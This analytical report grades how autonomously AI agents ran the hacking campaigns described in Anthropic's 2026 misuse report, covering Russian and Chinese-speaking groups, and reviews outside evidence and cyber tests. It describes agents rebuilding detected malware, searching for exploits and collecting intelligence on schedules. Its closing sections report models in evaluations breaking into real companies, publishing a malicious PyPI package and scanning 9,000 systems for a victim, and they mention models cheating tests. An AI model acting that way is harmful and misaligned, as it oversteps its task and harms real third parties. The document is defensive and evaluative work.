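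Russian spies have also replaced malware quickly without a loop of this kind. In May 2025, researchers exposed a program used by COLDRIVER, another Russian state group. Shields (2025), of Google's threat intelligence team, reports that the group was using new malware families five days later and that Google never saw the old program again. Nobody outside the group knows how long it had been working on the replacements. A group with finished malware in reserve can switch in a day, so a fast change is weak evidence of AI. Replacing malware repeatedly without a reserve would be new, but nobody has published data showing that GTG-20006 did this.

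### What Microsoft found

Microsoft published its account of the hotel attacks on 31 July 2026, six weeks before Anthropic's report. It called the campaign CaptiveCrunch, after captive portals, the web pages guests must get past to use hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft said Storm-2945 had been running "AI-augmented operations" since February, beginning with phishing for Microsoft 365 accounts, and had been redirecting guests' traffic since early May.

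Anthropic and Microsoft are clearly describing the same activity. Both report phishing that let the attackers register their own devices, as well as fake updates on hotel networks. Anthropic lists a program called CloudSyncSvc among the group's malware, and the main implant Microsoft found pretended to be a "Cloud Sync Service". Microsoft's evidence came from infected computers and networks, which Anthropic wouldn't normally see, so it is good support for the claim that these attacks reached real victims.

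Microsoft gives weaker support for the claims about AI. It writes that the group used AI "to support a significant portion of these operations". That could be a third of the operations or nearly all of them, and "support" could mean writing a fake web page or running a break-in from start to finish. Microsoft also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so some of what it knows about the group's use of AI may have come from them.

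The malware itself contained one possible sign of AI use. ChocoShell, a program that steals passwords and login sessions, had full comments explaining the reasons for each part of the code, including which Microsoft detections particular parts were supposed to avoid. Microsoft thinks the author might have used AI to write it. Language models tend to comment their code thoroughly, and a process that rewrites malware after each detection would be expected to produce notes about specific detections. But a person could have received the same comments by asking a model for help once, or could have written them without AI. Even if AI wrote the program, the comments don't show who decided to use it or whether anybody checked it first.

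The control panel, which Microsoft named FruitStone, is better evidence of human involvement. Microsoft found that it was made for more than one human operator. Each could have an account, and the panel listed who was logged in and from where. Operators could look through the files on a victim's computer, type commands, request a screenshot or a sound recording, and send a new version of the malware to an infected machine. The list of logins suggests that the group expected people to do at least some of this work, because it would have had little use for the list if agents did it all.

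Anthropic writes that the group used Claude to "redeploy" malware that security products had flagged, but doesn't say what this involved. Agents may themselves have replaced the malware on victims' computers, or they may only have prepared a new version, which an operator then sent out from the panel. In the second case, agents would have rebuilt the malware unattended, but a person would have decided when to deploy it.

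Microsoft describes what the panel could do, but not how often anyone used it. The group may have built it for more operators than it had. The operation could also have run for long periods without a person, because the main implant did much of the spying automatically. It could record keystrokes, copy files of the types an operator had selected, and restore its own settings if a defender removed them. Spyware did all of this before language models existed, so little activity on the control panel wouldn't mean that an AI agent was at work.

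Anthropic includes GTG-20006 among attackers who handled data in volumes that "no individual human operator could manage manually". That may be true, but the comparison is weaker for a group with several operators, which could presumably have added staff when needed if it does belong to the SVR. Some of the campaign's reach may have come from the number of people working on it, which neither company has published.

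### Grades for GTG-20006

Keeping access is the step that most clearly ran without a person, although the grade for rebuilding malware is correct only if the loop worked as the group designed it. This report does not grade reconnaissance because Anthropic describes the AI's tasks but not who ordered or checked them.

| Step | Who decided | Who carried it out | Who checked | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
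| Choosing targets | A person, although the hotel attacks reached any guest who connected | Claude gathered information for phishing lists | Not stated | Human-directed |
| Reconnaissance | Not stated | Claude identified email and remote-access systems | Not stated | Not stated |
| Getting in | A person chose the targets and adjusted the phishing workflows | Claude ran the workflows and parts of the break-ins | AI monitored for successful phishing, and a person refined the workflows | Human-directed for break-ins, supervised for phishing |
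| Extending access | A person directed the movement through networks | Claude, for part of the work | Not stated | Human-directed |
| Taking data | Not stated for most thefts | Scheduled jobs copied cloud storage, and AI extracted and sorted other data | Not stated | Unattended for cloud storage, not stated for the rest |
| Keeping access | The group set up the scheduled jobs and the malware loop in advance | Scheduled jobs renewed tokens, and agents rebuilt malware | Agents tested whether security products detected the malware | Unattended for renewing tokens and, by design, for rebuilding malware; not stated for redeploying it |
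| Using or selling the data | Not stated | The group analysed the drone software, probably with Claude, and used hotel guests' data to focus later attacks | Not stated | Not stated |

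## A Chinese-speaking group that automated research and collection

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group, ran AI agents on a timer, whereas the Russian spies had used timers for simple chores such as renewing access tokens. Thirteen of the group's agents collected documents on a schedule, while others kept searching for unknown software flaws. Anthropic writes that both kinds of work "kept operating while its owners were away". Neither involves breaking into systems, however, and people took a larger part in the group's break-ins.

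The team is probably based in Changsha, and its two undergraduates were studying computing at a university in the same province, Hunan. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive hacking. CyberScoop attributes the search for flaws to the two undergraduates, but Anthropic refers to "multiple operators" and doesn't say which of them did what. If the team was much larger than two, its members could have done more of the work without AI.

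### What the group took

GTG-10007 targeted roughly fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, technology, healthcare, finance and manufacturing, as well as government agencies in several parts of the world. Anthropic describes only three successes:

- The group broke into an education-technology company and copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from its cloud storage.
- It got into a retailer's live systems, reached internal machines and showed that it could make changes. Anthropic doesn't report that it stole anything there.
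- It retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic doesn't say how many people this affected.

Three out of fifty is 6%, but that isn't a success rate, because the fifty may include organisations that the group only scanned, and Anthropic may have left out other break-ins.

### Scouting by swarm

The group ran several projects at once, using shared tools and servers. The projects covered break-ins, scouting of foreign government networks, research into security products, custom malware, and document collection.

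A lead agent and its subagents did much of the scouting, which involved choosing targets from sectors of interest, finding systems that organisations had exposed to the internet, and checking them for known weaknesses. Each round's findings added targets for the next.

This makes it hard to say who chose the fifty organisations. A person may have chosen a sector and used the scanning to find organisations in it. Anthropic says that the scanning "ran continuously" but does not say whether anyone took part, so an operator may have removed names between rounds. It also does not say how many subagents ran at once or how long they worked.

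### Memory in practice

GTG-10007's agents used their saved files to resume an interrupted campaign. The scouting agents also used them to build on the results of earlier rounds, and the agents looking for flaws used them to accumulate knowledge about the products they studied.

An operator could also write a standing instruction once and have it apply to every later session. Like turning off approvals, this makes the number of human decisions look small, because one decision covers many actions.

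Memory can also preserve mistakes. If an agent saves a false credential, like those Claude gave GTG-1002's operators, later sessions will start with it. GTG-10007 may have been trying to prevent this when it told the agents searching for flaws to require evidence.

Anthropic says a timer started the document collection. It doesn't say this about the intrusions, so the operators may have started every one of those sessions themselves.

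### The search for unknown flaws

Anthropic calls the research programme, which produces working exploits, an "exploit foundry". It argues that attackers have always been short of such exploits and of people skilled enough to use them.

The agents worked much as a human researcher does. They read a product's software, guessed where it might be weak and wrote code to test the guess. Then they tried the code on a copy of the product in the group's lab and kept changing the code until it worked.

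The programme focused mainly on a major security product that companies install to detect intruders. The research found multiple unknown flaws in it, which Anthropic says the group validated in its lab. A workflow that studied network appliances, such as firewalls, yielded "more than a dozen possible zero day findings in a single month".

A "possible" finding may be only a flaw that a model reported, without a working test on a copy of the product to validate it. Some of the dozen were probably real, since the programme also produced working exploits for several families of appliances, but Anthropic doesn't say how many were.

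The share of AI-reported flaws that prove real has varied widely in defensive work. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic has used Claude since April 2026 to look for flaws in important software so that they can be fixed. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6% of them, according to Techzine. For curl, a widely used program for transferring data, 19 of 34 published reports of AI-found flaws turned out not to describe security flaws, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). If GTG-10007 had thirteen possible findings, about twelve would be real at the Glasswing rate and at most six at the curl rate. The higher rate comes from Mythos Preview, a stronger model than the group had.

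The number of repaired flaws doesn't show which of these rates is right. The security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among 26,153 Glasswing findings, but only a tenth of the findings had reached Anthropic's disclosure list by then. Most of the rest may be real flaws that no one has dealt with yet.

False findings would have caused GTG-10007 few problems, because its workflow included testing. Agents may also have validated the flaws in the security product, although Anthropic writes that "the actor" did so. People presumably chose the products and set up the lab, but the search could then continue without them, so it counts as unattended.

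Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, writes that the group ran its exploit foundries against about fifty organisations. This merges two activities, because the agents tested their exploits on lab copies while a separate workflow attacked real organisations. The group did try to exploit the same types of appliances as in the lab at several government organisations. But Anthropic calls these "exploitation attempts" and doesn't connect any of the three successes with a flaw the agents had discovered. The research shows that agents can produce exploits without a person present, but it doesn't show that these exploits got the group into any system.

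### Thirteen agents on a schedule

The thirteen collection agents visited websites open to anyone. They downloaded social media material and pages from American military and government sites, including contract postings. The wider collection platform also gathered military doctrine, official publications, defence news and policy papers. Another set of programs summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report, and the digests went to a portal for distribution.

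Anthropic says the agents ran on a schedule "with no human in the loop", so the grade is "unattended". The evidence that AI was involved in each run is stronger than for GTG-20006's scheduled thefts from cloud storage, which an ordinary script may have carried out. But crawlers did the downloading, as they have for search engines since the 1990s. A model would have been more useful for picking out relevant pages and writing the summaries, which is slow work for human analysts.

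The collection platform that Anthropic describes under the heading "Autonomous espionage" gathered public web pages. Some of the sites tried to block bots, and the group used commercial proxies and other methods to get around this, but it didn't need a stolen password or a software flaw. The heading and the phrase "no human in the loop" could together wrongly suggest that agents were breaking into military networks by themselves.

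Breaking into a company's internal network is much harder to run unattended than crawling public websites, because the network has defences meant to keep strangers out. A crawler that fails to load a page can try again the next day, but an intruder that sets off an alarm may lose access for good. An agent inside an unfamiliar network also has to work out where it is and what to try next, so it can't rely on a daily routine as much as a crawler can.

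Collecting public documents can still do harm. A contract notice, a base newsletter and an officer's social media posts may together reveal something that none of them reveals alone, and agents can read far more of them than a small team could. But thirteen agents doing this on a timer is very weak evidence that they could steal data from a defended network the same way.

### Where people came in

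The operators mainly developed the workflows, read the output and took part in intrusions. Some intrusions used what Anthropic calls "autonomous exploitation workflows", and others used weak passwords, stolen credentials or exposed administration pages. Once the group had access to an internal network, an AI assistant mapped the machines, gathered credentials and data, copied material to the group's servers and moved on to the next machine.

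People therefore worked before and after the agents during research and collection, and alongside them during the break-ins. Anthropic doesn't describe what an operator did during a break-in. The operator could have done anything from typing commands to watching the assistant and occasionally correcting it.

It is also unclear when the operator joined. A workflow may have broken into a system on its own and left the next steps to a person, or it may have found a way in for the operator to use. "Supervised" is the safer grade, because Anthropic mentions that people were involved in these intrusions and never says that an entry happened without them.

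### The theft from a foreign government

Anthropic writes that the group used its AI workflows to target organisations around the world but concentrated its hands-on work "exclusively on domestic China victims". This seems inconsistent with the theft of citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government.

Anthropic doesn't claim that agents stole the agency's records by themselves, although the statement, taken literally, suggests that no operator worked hands-on. Its only example from GTG-10007 of work with no person involved is the collection of documents from public websites. It also leaves the group out of its examples of agents stealing from several victims with minimal supervision. An unattended theft from a foreign government would be the most important event in the case, so Anthropic would probably have included it in these examples if it had happened.

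"Hands-on" may instead refer only to work inside a victim's internal network, which Anthropic describes just before the statement. The group may never have entered the agency's network. A badly protected website can return private records to anyone who sends the right request, and GTG-50029 collected 140,000 records through an exposed search function. Anthropic's wording fits this reading. Anthropic says the group "compromised" the education company and "gained access" to the retailer, but "targeted" the agency and retrieved records.

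The statement may also just be careless. "Exclusively" implies that all of the hands-on work was in China, but Anthropic may have meant only that most of it was, as "concentrated" implies.

The reading about internal networks fits the text best, but it doesn't show who took the records. An operator could have sent the requests, or an agent could have found the weakness and collected everything overnight, so the grade for this theft has to be "not stated".

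Anthropic doesn't give the nationality of the education company or the retailer, but if the statement is accurate, both are probably Chinese, because the group appears to have worked inside their systems.

### Whether the group worked for a state

Anthropic calls GTG-10007 a "sustained espionage operation", which fits the foreign part of its work. The group scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and its agents collected material that Anthropic considers "aligned with state intelligence priorities". The portal for distributing digests also suggests that the group meant them for people other than the portal's builders.

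But Anthropic doesn't say that any government ordered the work, paid for it or received the results. It was more direct about GTG-1002, which it assessed "with high confidence" to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The Record noted that Anthropic didn't explain that group's link to Beijing, and a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry complained of "accusations made without evidence".

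The Chinese victims make the group's motive less clear. The group scanned more than a dozen Chinese companies, which would be about a quarter of all its targets if they are among the fifty. A Chinese intelligence service could presumably get data from a company in China without hacking it. But students' personal data is worth money to criminals, and breaking into a local retailer would be good practice for someone who wants a job in offensive hacking. The operators may also have done some work for a state customer and some for themselves.

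The student's internship and job interview with Sangfor and QiAnXin show an interest in the security business, but they are not evidence that either company knew about the operation.

A Chinese state customer is plausible, but "state-sponsored" goes further than the published evidence supports. A list of the people who logged in to the portal would be much better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published one. This also matters for judging how much was automated, because a customer could have chosen subjects and targets in conversations that never went through Claude.

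### Grades for GTG-10007

The search for flaws and the collection of public documents have their own rows in the table because neither is a break-in. The break-ins are graded "supervised" on the assumption that the AI assistant carried out several actions at a time. If an operator ordered each action, the grade should be "human-directed".

| Step | Who decided | Who carried it out | Who checked | Grade |
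|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People probably chose the sectors, and scanning added organisations | AI workflows | Not stated | Supervised |
| Reconnaissance | A lead agent divided the work | Subagents, with ordinary scanning tools | People read the output | Not stated, though probably unattended for long periods |
| Finding unknown flaws | People set up the research, and agents decided what to test | Agents | Agents tested exploits on lab copies | Unattended |
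| Getting in | Not stated | Automated workflows in some cases, not stated in others | Not stated | Supervised |
| Extending access | Not stated, but an operator took part | An AI assistant | Not stated | Supervised |
| Taking victims' data | Not stated, but an operator took part in the hands-on intrusions | An AI assistant in the hands-on intrusions | Not stated | Supervised, but not stated for the Southeast Asian agency |
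| Collecting public documents | People set up the agents and their schedule | Thirteen agents, with ordinary crawlers | Software scored the material | Unattended |
| Keeping access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Using or selling the data | Not stated | Software distributed digests of public material, and the use of stolen data is unknown | Not stated | Not stated |

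## What Anthropic could and could not see

Anthropic investigates attacks by looking at what the attacker got Claude to do, which is unusual. A victim, or a security firm working for the victim, can instead see what the attacker did to the victim's machines. Anthropic's view could leave gaps in all five cases. For example, if a government customer had phoned GTG-10007 and asked for everything on a particular air base, Anthropic would have seen the agents collect the documents but would not have known about the call.

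### What passes through Claude

A model provider handles everything its model reads and writes, which for an agent includes the output of every command. If an agent lists the files on a victim's server, the list passes through Anthropic's systems. The standing instructions that attackers give their agents do too, which is presumably how Anthropic could add an appendix on the "skills" attackers had written. Some attackers may also have told Claude what they wanted, since Anthropic describes access to an unreleased Claude model as GTG-50020's "stated goal".

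Anthropic also knows when each request arrived. Those times are probably the best evidence for its statement that some agents worked for hours or days with little human input.

These records don't show work that attackers do by hand outside Claude, such as typing a command in another window or talking to an accomplice on Telegram. The spies of GTG-20006, for example, could send commands to infected computers through their own control panel. Anthropic also can't necessarily watch a program run after Claude writes it, because a finished program contacts Claude only if someone designed it to.

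Anthropic reports that no human was involved in GTG-20006's scheduled jobs but doesn't explain how it knows. If the jobs were scripts that ran without Claude, Anthropic would have seen the code but not the thefts. If Claude took part in every run, requests would have arrived at regular times, which would be good evidence that nobody was starting the jobs by hand.

Even the requests that reach Claude can be hard to interpret. A message that appears to come from the user may have been typed by a person or generated by an agent framework. Approvals are even harder to identify, because a framework can ask its operator to approve a risky command entirely on the operator's own machine, and Claude then receives only the command's output. If that output arrives after ten minutes, the provider may be unable to tell whether someone spent that time deciding or the command took that long to run.

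Stolen keys make a campaign even harder to see, because an attacker who rotates them mixes the campaign's requests with those of several genuine customers. Anthropic has to separate the attacker's requests from the customers' to piece the campaign together, and it may miss some of them.

### Unseen people and unseen models

Anthropic's records can make an attack look more or less automated than it was, depending on how actions outside those records are counted. If an attack takes 1,000 actions, and Claude takes 500 of them, another company's model takes 300, and a person does 200 by hand, AI's share is 80%. If Anthropic counts only the actions in its own records, the share looks like 100%. If it learns about the whole attack from the victim and assumes that people did everything Claude didn't, the share looks like 50%.

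Unseen work by another model mainly affects the judgement of who carried out an attack, while unseen conversations among the attackers mainly affect the judgement of who decided on it, because people who have agreed on a target don't need to tell Claude how they chose it. The missing conversations are probably the more serious problem in these five cases, since there is already less published evidence about who decided on the attacks than about who carried them out.

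In three of the cases, there are signs that the attackers also used other models. The best evidence is a report by French journalists that the hacktivist GTG-50029 also used a Chinese model.

GTG-50020's unsupervised pipeline sent its requests through a "local model gateway", a program that sits between an agent and the models it uses. The group had stolen keys for several providers' models, so the gateway could have divided the work among those models. But a gateway is also useful with Claude alone, for example to switch between keys.

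In the Russian case, Microsoft thanked OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which may mean that the spies used OpenAI's models too. But OpenAI could also have helped by searching its records and finding nothing. None of this shows how much work other models did, so it can't be used to correct the grades.

Anthropic probably has its clearest view of an attack during the break-in and a much poorer one afterwards, when the thieves look for a buyer. When an agent carries out a break-in, the live part goes through Claude one command at a time. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026), a review of the September report in Maier's AI newsletter, lists among the report's limitations that visibility ends once an operation goes live, but Anthropic wrote this about influence operations, in which Claude writes a post and people read it somewhere else.

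### How the cases were selected

The five cases are ones that Anthropic both detected and chose to publish. An agent that sends thousands of requests overnight probably stands out more than a person who asks for a little code twice a week, so the attackers Anthropic catches may rely more on automation than those it misses. From the cases it detected, Anthropic published the most "notable and novel", and heavy automation was a large part of what made them novel.

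To correct for this, a reader would need to know how many operations Anthropic disrupted in total, but the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse, as Martin pointed out in The Record. Anthropic names three of the five campaigns as examples of its most autonomous level. If it disrupted 20 hacking operations in those nine months, at least 15% of them were that autonomous, but if it disrupted 2,000 and no others reached that level, the share was 0.15%.

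### The study of 832 accounts

Anthropic's study of banned accounts comes closest to a wider count. It is no more independent than the September report, but it covers 832 accounts rather than a handful of cases. Anthropic summarized what each user had done with Claude. Guru and colleagues then matched the attack techniques in the summaries to MITRE's catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

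They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three components: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the actual or possible impact. Because the components are added, someone who builds working malware still counts as a risk even if no victim is known. If they were multiplied, as security specialists often do, a zero in any one would make the whole score zero. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, and is only weak evidence of whether an attack succeeded.

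Although 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, people can use an agent without leaving it to work alone, so that figure is weaker evidence of automation than the figures on work inside victims' networks. Only 54 accounts had used AI to move from machine to machine, and this activity made up 0.7% of all the observations. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models mostly in the early stages of an attack and less once they are inside. Anthropic's statement that AI ran or orchestrated the work in the majority of the operations it reported in September therefore shouldn't be applied to everyone the company bans.

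The study found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, although the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Observations of users searching for accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. These three changes are fairly small, but they suggest that more attackers were asking for help during live operations.

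Guru and colleagues' most quoted conclusion is that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates the riskiest attackers from the rest. The part about skill has decent support. A user's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). The number of techniques a person used had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27.

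The claim about orchestration is supported by much less evidence. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for an agent that chains the steps of an attack together without a person, so the study could not count how many of the 832 accounts had done this. The claim rests largely on one case, GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. That case shows that orchestration can make an attacker dangerous, but not that it usually sets the worst attackers apart.

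The strongest marker the researchers could measure was a technique, moving between machines. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The researchers write that their scoring gives such techniques the most weight, so the comparison is partly circular, since accounts that used them were bound to score higher.

The study therefore provides a rough base rate for the use of AI inside victims' networks, about one account in fifteen, but none for attacks that ran unattended. The rough figure has problems of its own:

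- An account isn't a campaign, since one group may use several accounts.
- The accounts left out for lack of detail probably include many people whom Anthropic banned after a few requests, so the true share among all banned accounts is likely to be lower.
- Attackers who work entirely on stolen keys, as GTG-50029 did for a month, may have no account of their own for Anthropic to ban.
- The data end in March 2026, so they cover only about the first four months of the period in the September report.

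Verizon used eleven months of the same data in its 2026 report on data breaches. The report brought the findings to more readers, but it isn't an independent source for them.

### What outsiders confirmed

Outside evidence varies a great deal from case to case. It is best for the Russian campaign and missing for two of the others.

| Case | What outsiders confirmed | What rests on Anthropic alone |
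|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | ShinyHunters steals data and extorts companies on a large scale | The affiliates' use of Claude, and the agents' share of the work |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | Nothing specific to this campaign | The attacks on AI companies, the earlier theft of 26 gigabytes, and the unsupervised pipeline |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | French journalists described what is very likely the same campaign, including the use of Claude | The 14 break-ins, the work of the subagents, and the claim that one person did it all |
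| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Microsoft documented the hotel attacks, the phishing and some use of AI, and ReversingLabs had samples of the malware | The rebuilding of malware by agents, the jobs that ran without people, and the theft of drone software |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group | Nothing specific to this campaign | The break-ins, the search for unknown flaws, and the thirteen collection agents |

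Outsiders who studied the same events mostly found what Anthropic found. The main disagreement is over whether one person or a team was behind the French campaign. The overall agreement is a good reason to believe Anthropic's account of which organisations the attackers targeted and what tools they used, including in the cases nobody else has examined.

Outside evidence gives weaker support to Anthropic's account of autonomy, because no outsider has confirmed who made the decisions in any of the five cases. Microsoft came closest, but it wrote only that AI supported "a significant portion" of the Russian operations. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm more, because a victim's records contain the command that copied a database but not the conversation that led to it.

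News coverage doesn't fill this gap. The summary of Shao's article in Fortune applies Anthropic's phrase "nearly all of the work" to the theft from about 200 customers, not to the theft of access tokens. A reader who sees both versions could easily mistake them for two pieces of evidence.

The general trend has better outside support. In November 2026, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* named six groups that had abused ARTEX, an AI framework for penetration testing. They include Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into telephone companies. This supports Anthropic's claim that such frameworks have spread among very different attackers. But Microsoft wrote that the groups used ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows", which sounds more like people with faster tools than like agents working alone.

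### Anthropic's interest and the experts' response

Anthropic sells the model that the attackers misused. The finding that agents could run large parts of a break-in with Claude is embarrassing for the company, but it also advertises what Claude can do. Maier argues that the report "inevitably doubles as a product-defence piece". He cites its statement that the attackers did not use the Fable and Mythos models, which he thinks subtly promotes Anthropic's newer and more heavily guarded products. The report also advises companies to buy AI access only through authorised channels, which is sensible because some resellers steal their customers' logins, but also helps Anthropic's sales.

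These interests would have a less obvious effect on what Anthropic writes about autonomy. Anthropic could impress people by playing up how much the agents did alone, or reassure them by emphasising that humans were still in charge, and it did some of both. Its statement that a person directed every step of several of the worst break-ins is fairly credible because it makes the story less dramatic.

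Anthropic's report describes no refusals by Claude in the cyber cases, and it is hard to judge whether any were left out. In the section on influence operations, Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Refusals matter for autonomy because someone often has to reword the request before the work can continue. If Claude often refused the hackers, they probably did more themselves than the report suggests.

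Martin quotes David Agranovich, who now works on adversarial security at Google, warning that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that "the only reason we know is because Anthropic dug into this". Agranovich, who was Russia director at the US National Security Council and founded Meta's team for disrupting such threats, added that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody gives them a reason to continue or requires them to.

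He is right about Claude's part in the attacks, but not about every attack, because Microsoft and ReliaQuest had disclosed the hotel campaign in July. His argument is also a good reason not to conclude from the report that criminals prefer Claude to other models, since a provider that published nothing would appear to have less misuse. But it isn't evidence that any particular statement about autonomy is accurate, because a company can deserve credit for publishing its cases and still describe them in a way that suits it.

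Security experts largely applauded the report, according to Martin. Martin also found it more useful than OpenAI's similar publications because it analyses several campaigns in depth and includes technical traces that defenders can search for. Maier praised the traces too, and the way the report sorts attacks by autonomy. His most serious objection is that Anthropic published no full logs or transcripts, which limits what others can verify.

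Publishing full transcripts would expose victims' data and teach other criminals how to run the same attacks. Anthropic could avoid both problems by publishing only how many messages a person typed for each victim, how long the agents ran without a human message, and how often Claude refused. These figures would leave out approvals that never reached Claude, and Anthropic would sometimes have to guess whether a person or a program had written a message. Even so, knowing whether the ShinyHunters affiliate typed four messages or four hundred in those 34 hours would give readers a much better idea of what "nearly all of the work" meant.

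## Whether other incidents and tests show AI breaking in unaided

An organisation that runs its own hacking test can see everything that goes into the model, so it knows whether a person helped. Such tests are the best evidence of whether AI can break into a network alone, but they reveal little about how criminals use it. A few break-ins in 2026 fall between tests and crimes. Models under test got into real companies' systems by accident, and a startup's agents got into Anthropic's systems.

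### A simulated network with no planted way in

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests what advanced AI models can do. For its cyber tests it builds ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the results on the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than an earlier range, and its designers did not plant a route to the goal, so a model has to find unintended weaknesses.

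OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 of 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's other run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

AISI put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) uses the quickest time, which came from one of twelve runs.

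The testers supplied the network and the goal and then left the models to it, so the runs count as unattended from start to finish. Three conditions made the job easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public would still face.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the intruder.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended.

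The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. In an earlier comparison of models, AISI noted that its ranges also had no penalty for setting off alerts. A model in such a range can take twenty actions in a row that would set off alerts and lose only time, while a real company might lock it out after the third.

According to the same comparison, the ranges start with the attacker already having some access to the network, so they leave out much of the work of getting in. This matters less here because many of the September intrusions began with a stolen key or login, which also gives an attacker initial access.

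High scores can also be misleading because models sometimes reach the goal in ways the test was not supposed to reward. In July 2026 AISI reported this kind of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When a test network has no planted route, it is harder to say which ways in are legitimate, so readers need to know how the models succeeded as well as how often.

Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, found clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on scenarios that require a complete attack, including recovery from mistakes, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate challenges to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The higher score on hard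 challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are rough. GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy in all eleven attempts but failed about two in five of Irregular's attack scenarios, so success on one network doesn't guarantee success on another.

OpenAI calls its formal threshold for this kind of ability "Critical". It says a model can reach the threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal, which is close to what "unattended" means for the middle steps of a campaign. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and AISI thinks its own result supports that rating.

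### Tests that reached real companies

Models like these have broken into real companies by accident several times. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face as agents, with no criminal directing them.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations and found six runs in which Claude had got out onto the internet and attacked real systems. Irregular ran the test environment, and a configuration mistake had left its machines online. The six runs made up three incidents:

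- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional company as its target, but a real company had the same name. In four separate runs Claude exploited weaknesses in the real company's systems and collected credentials. It eventually reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It created an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and published a malicious package under that name. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded it.
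- An unnamed research model couldn't reach its intended target and looked for others. It scanned about 9,000 and broke into one company's web application by basic, well-known methods.

On 10 September, the day Anthropic published its misuse report, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of Claude entering a third party's systems without permission.

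In these incidents, the testers supplied a hacking task, a fictional target and, by mistake, an internet connection. The models ran without the usual safeguards. Claude did everything else without an attacker guiding it. The evidence that Claude acted unattended is stronger here than in any of the five September campaigns, because the testers had the full transcripts and no reason to hide a human accomplice.

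The research model went furthest in picking its own victim, since a person had at least some say in choosing the targets in all five campaigns. It did so only because its assigned target was unreachable, and one success among 9,000 scanned systems looks more like a search for any system it could break into than a choice of victim. But a criminal who will take data from anybody works in much the same way.

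The real companies presumably had some security, but it isn't clear that anyone was watching for intruders. The earliest activity was in April, and Anthropic discovered the incidents in July by reading its own transcripts. This suggests that none of the three organisations had traced its break-in to Anthropic, and perhaps that none had noticed. Breaking into systems like these doesn't show that a model can get past an alert defender.

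Anthropic attributes the incidents to Claude mistaking its surroundings for a simulation and so thinking its actions were harmless. In one incident, Claude realized partway through that the target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to. Mythos 5 did not stop, although Anthropic thinks a person would have noticed that the PyPI account was real. An agent can therefore end an attack on its own as well as carry one out, but Claude did not reliably stop.

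AISI also had an accident, so not all the evidence comes from companies that sell the models. During a routine cyber evaluation, its agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October the institute published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that others will install.

### The October break-in at Anthropic

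In the next case, people meant to break in. In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed limited access, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

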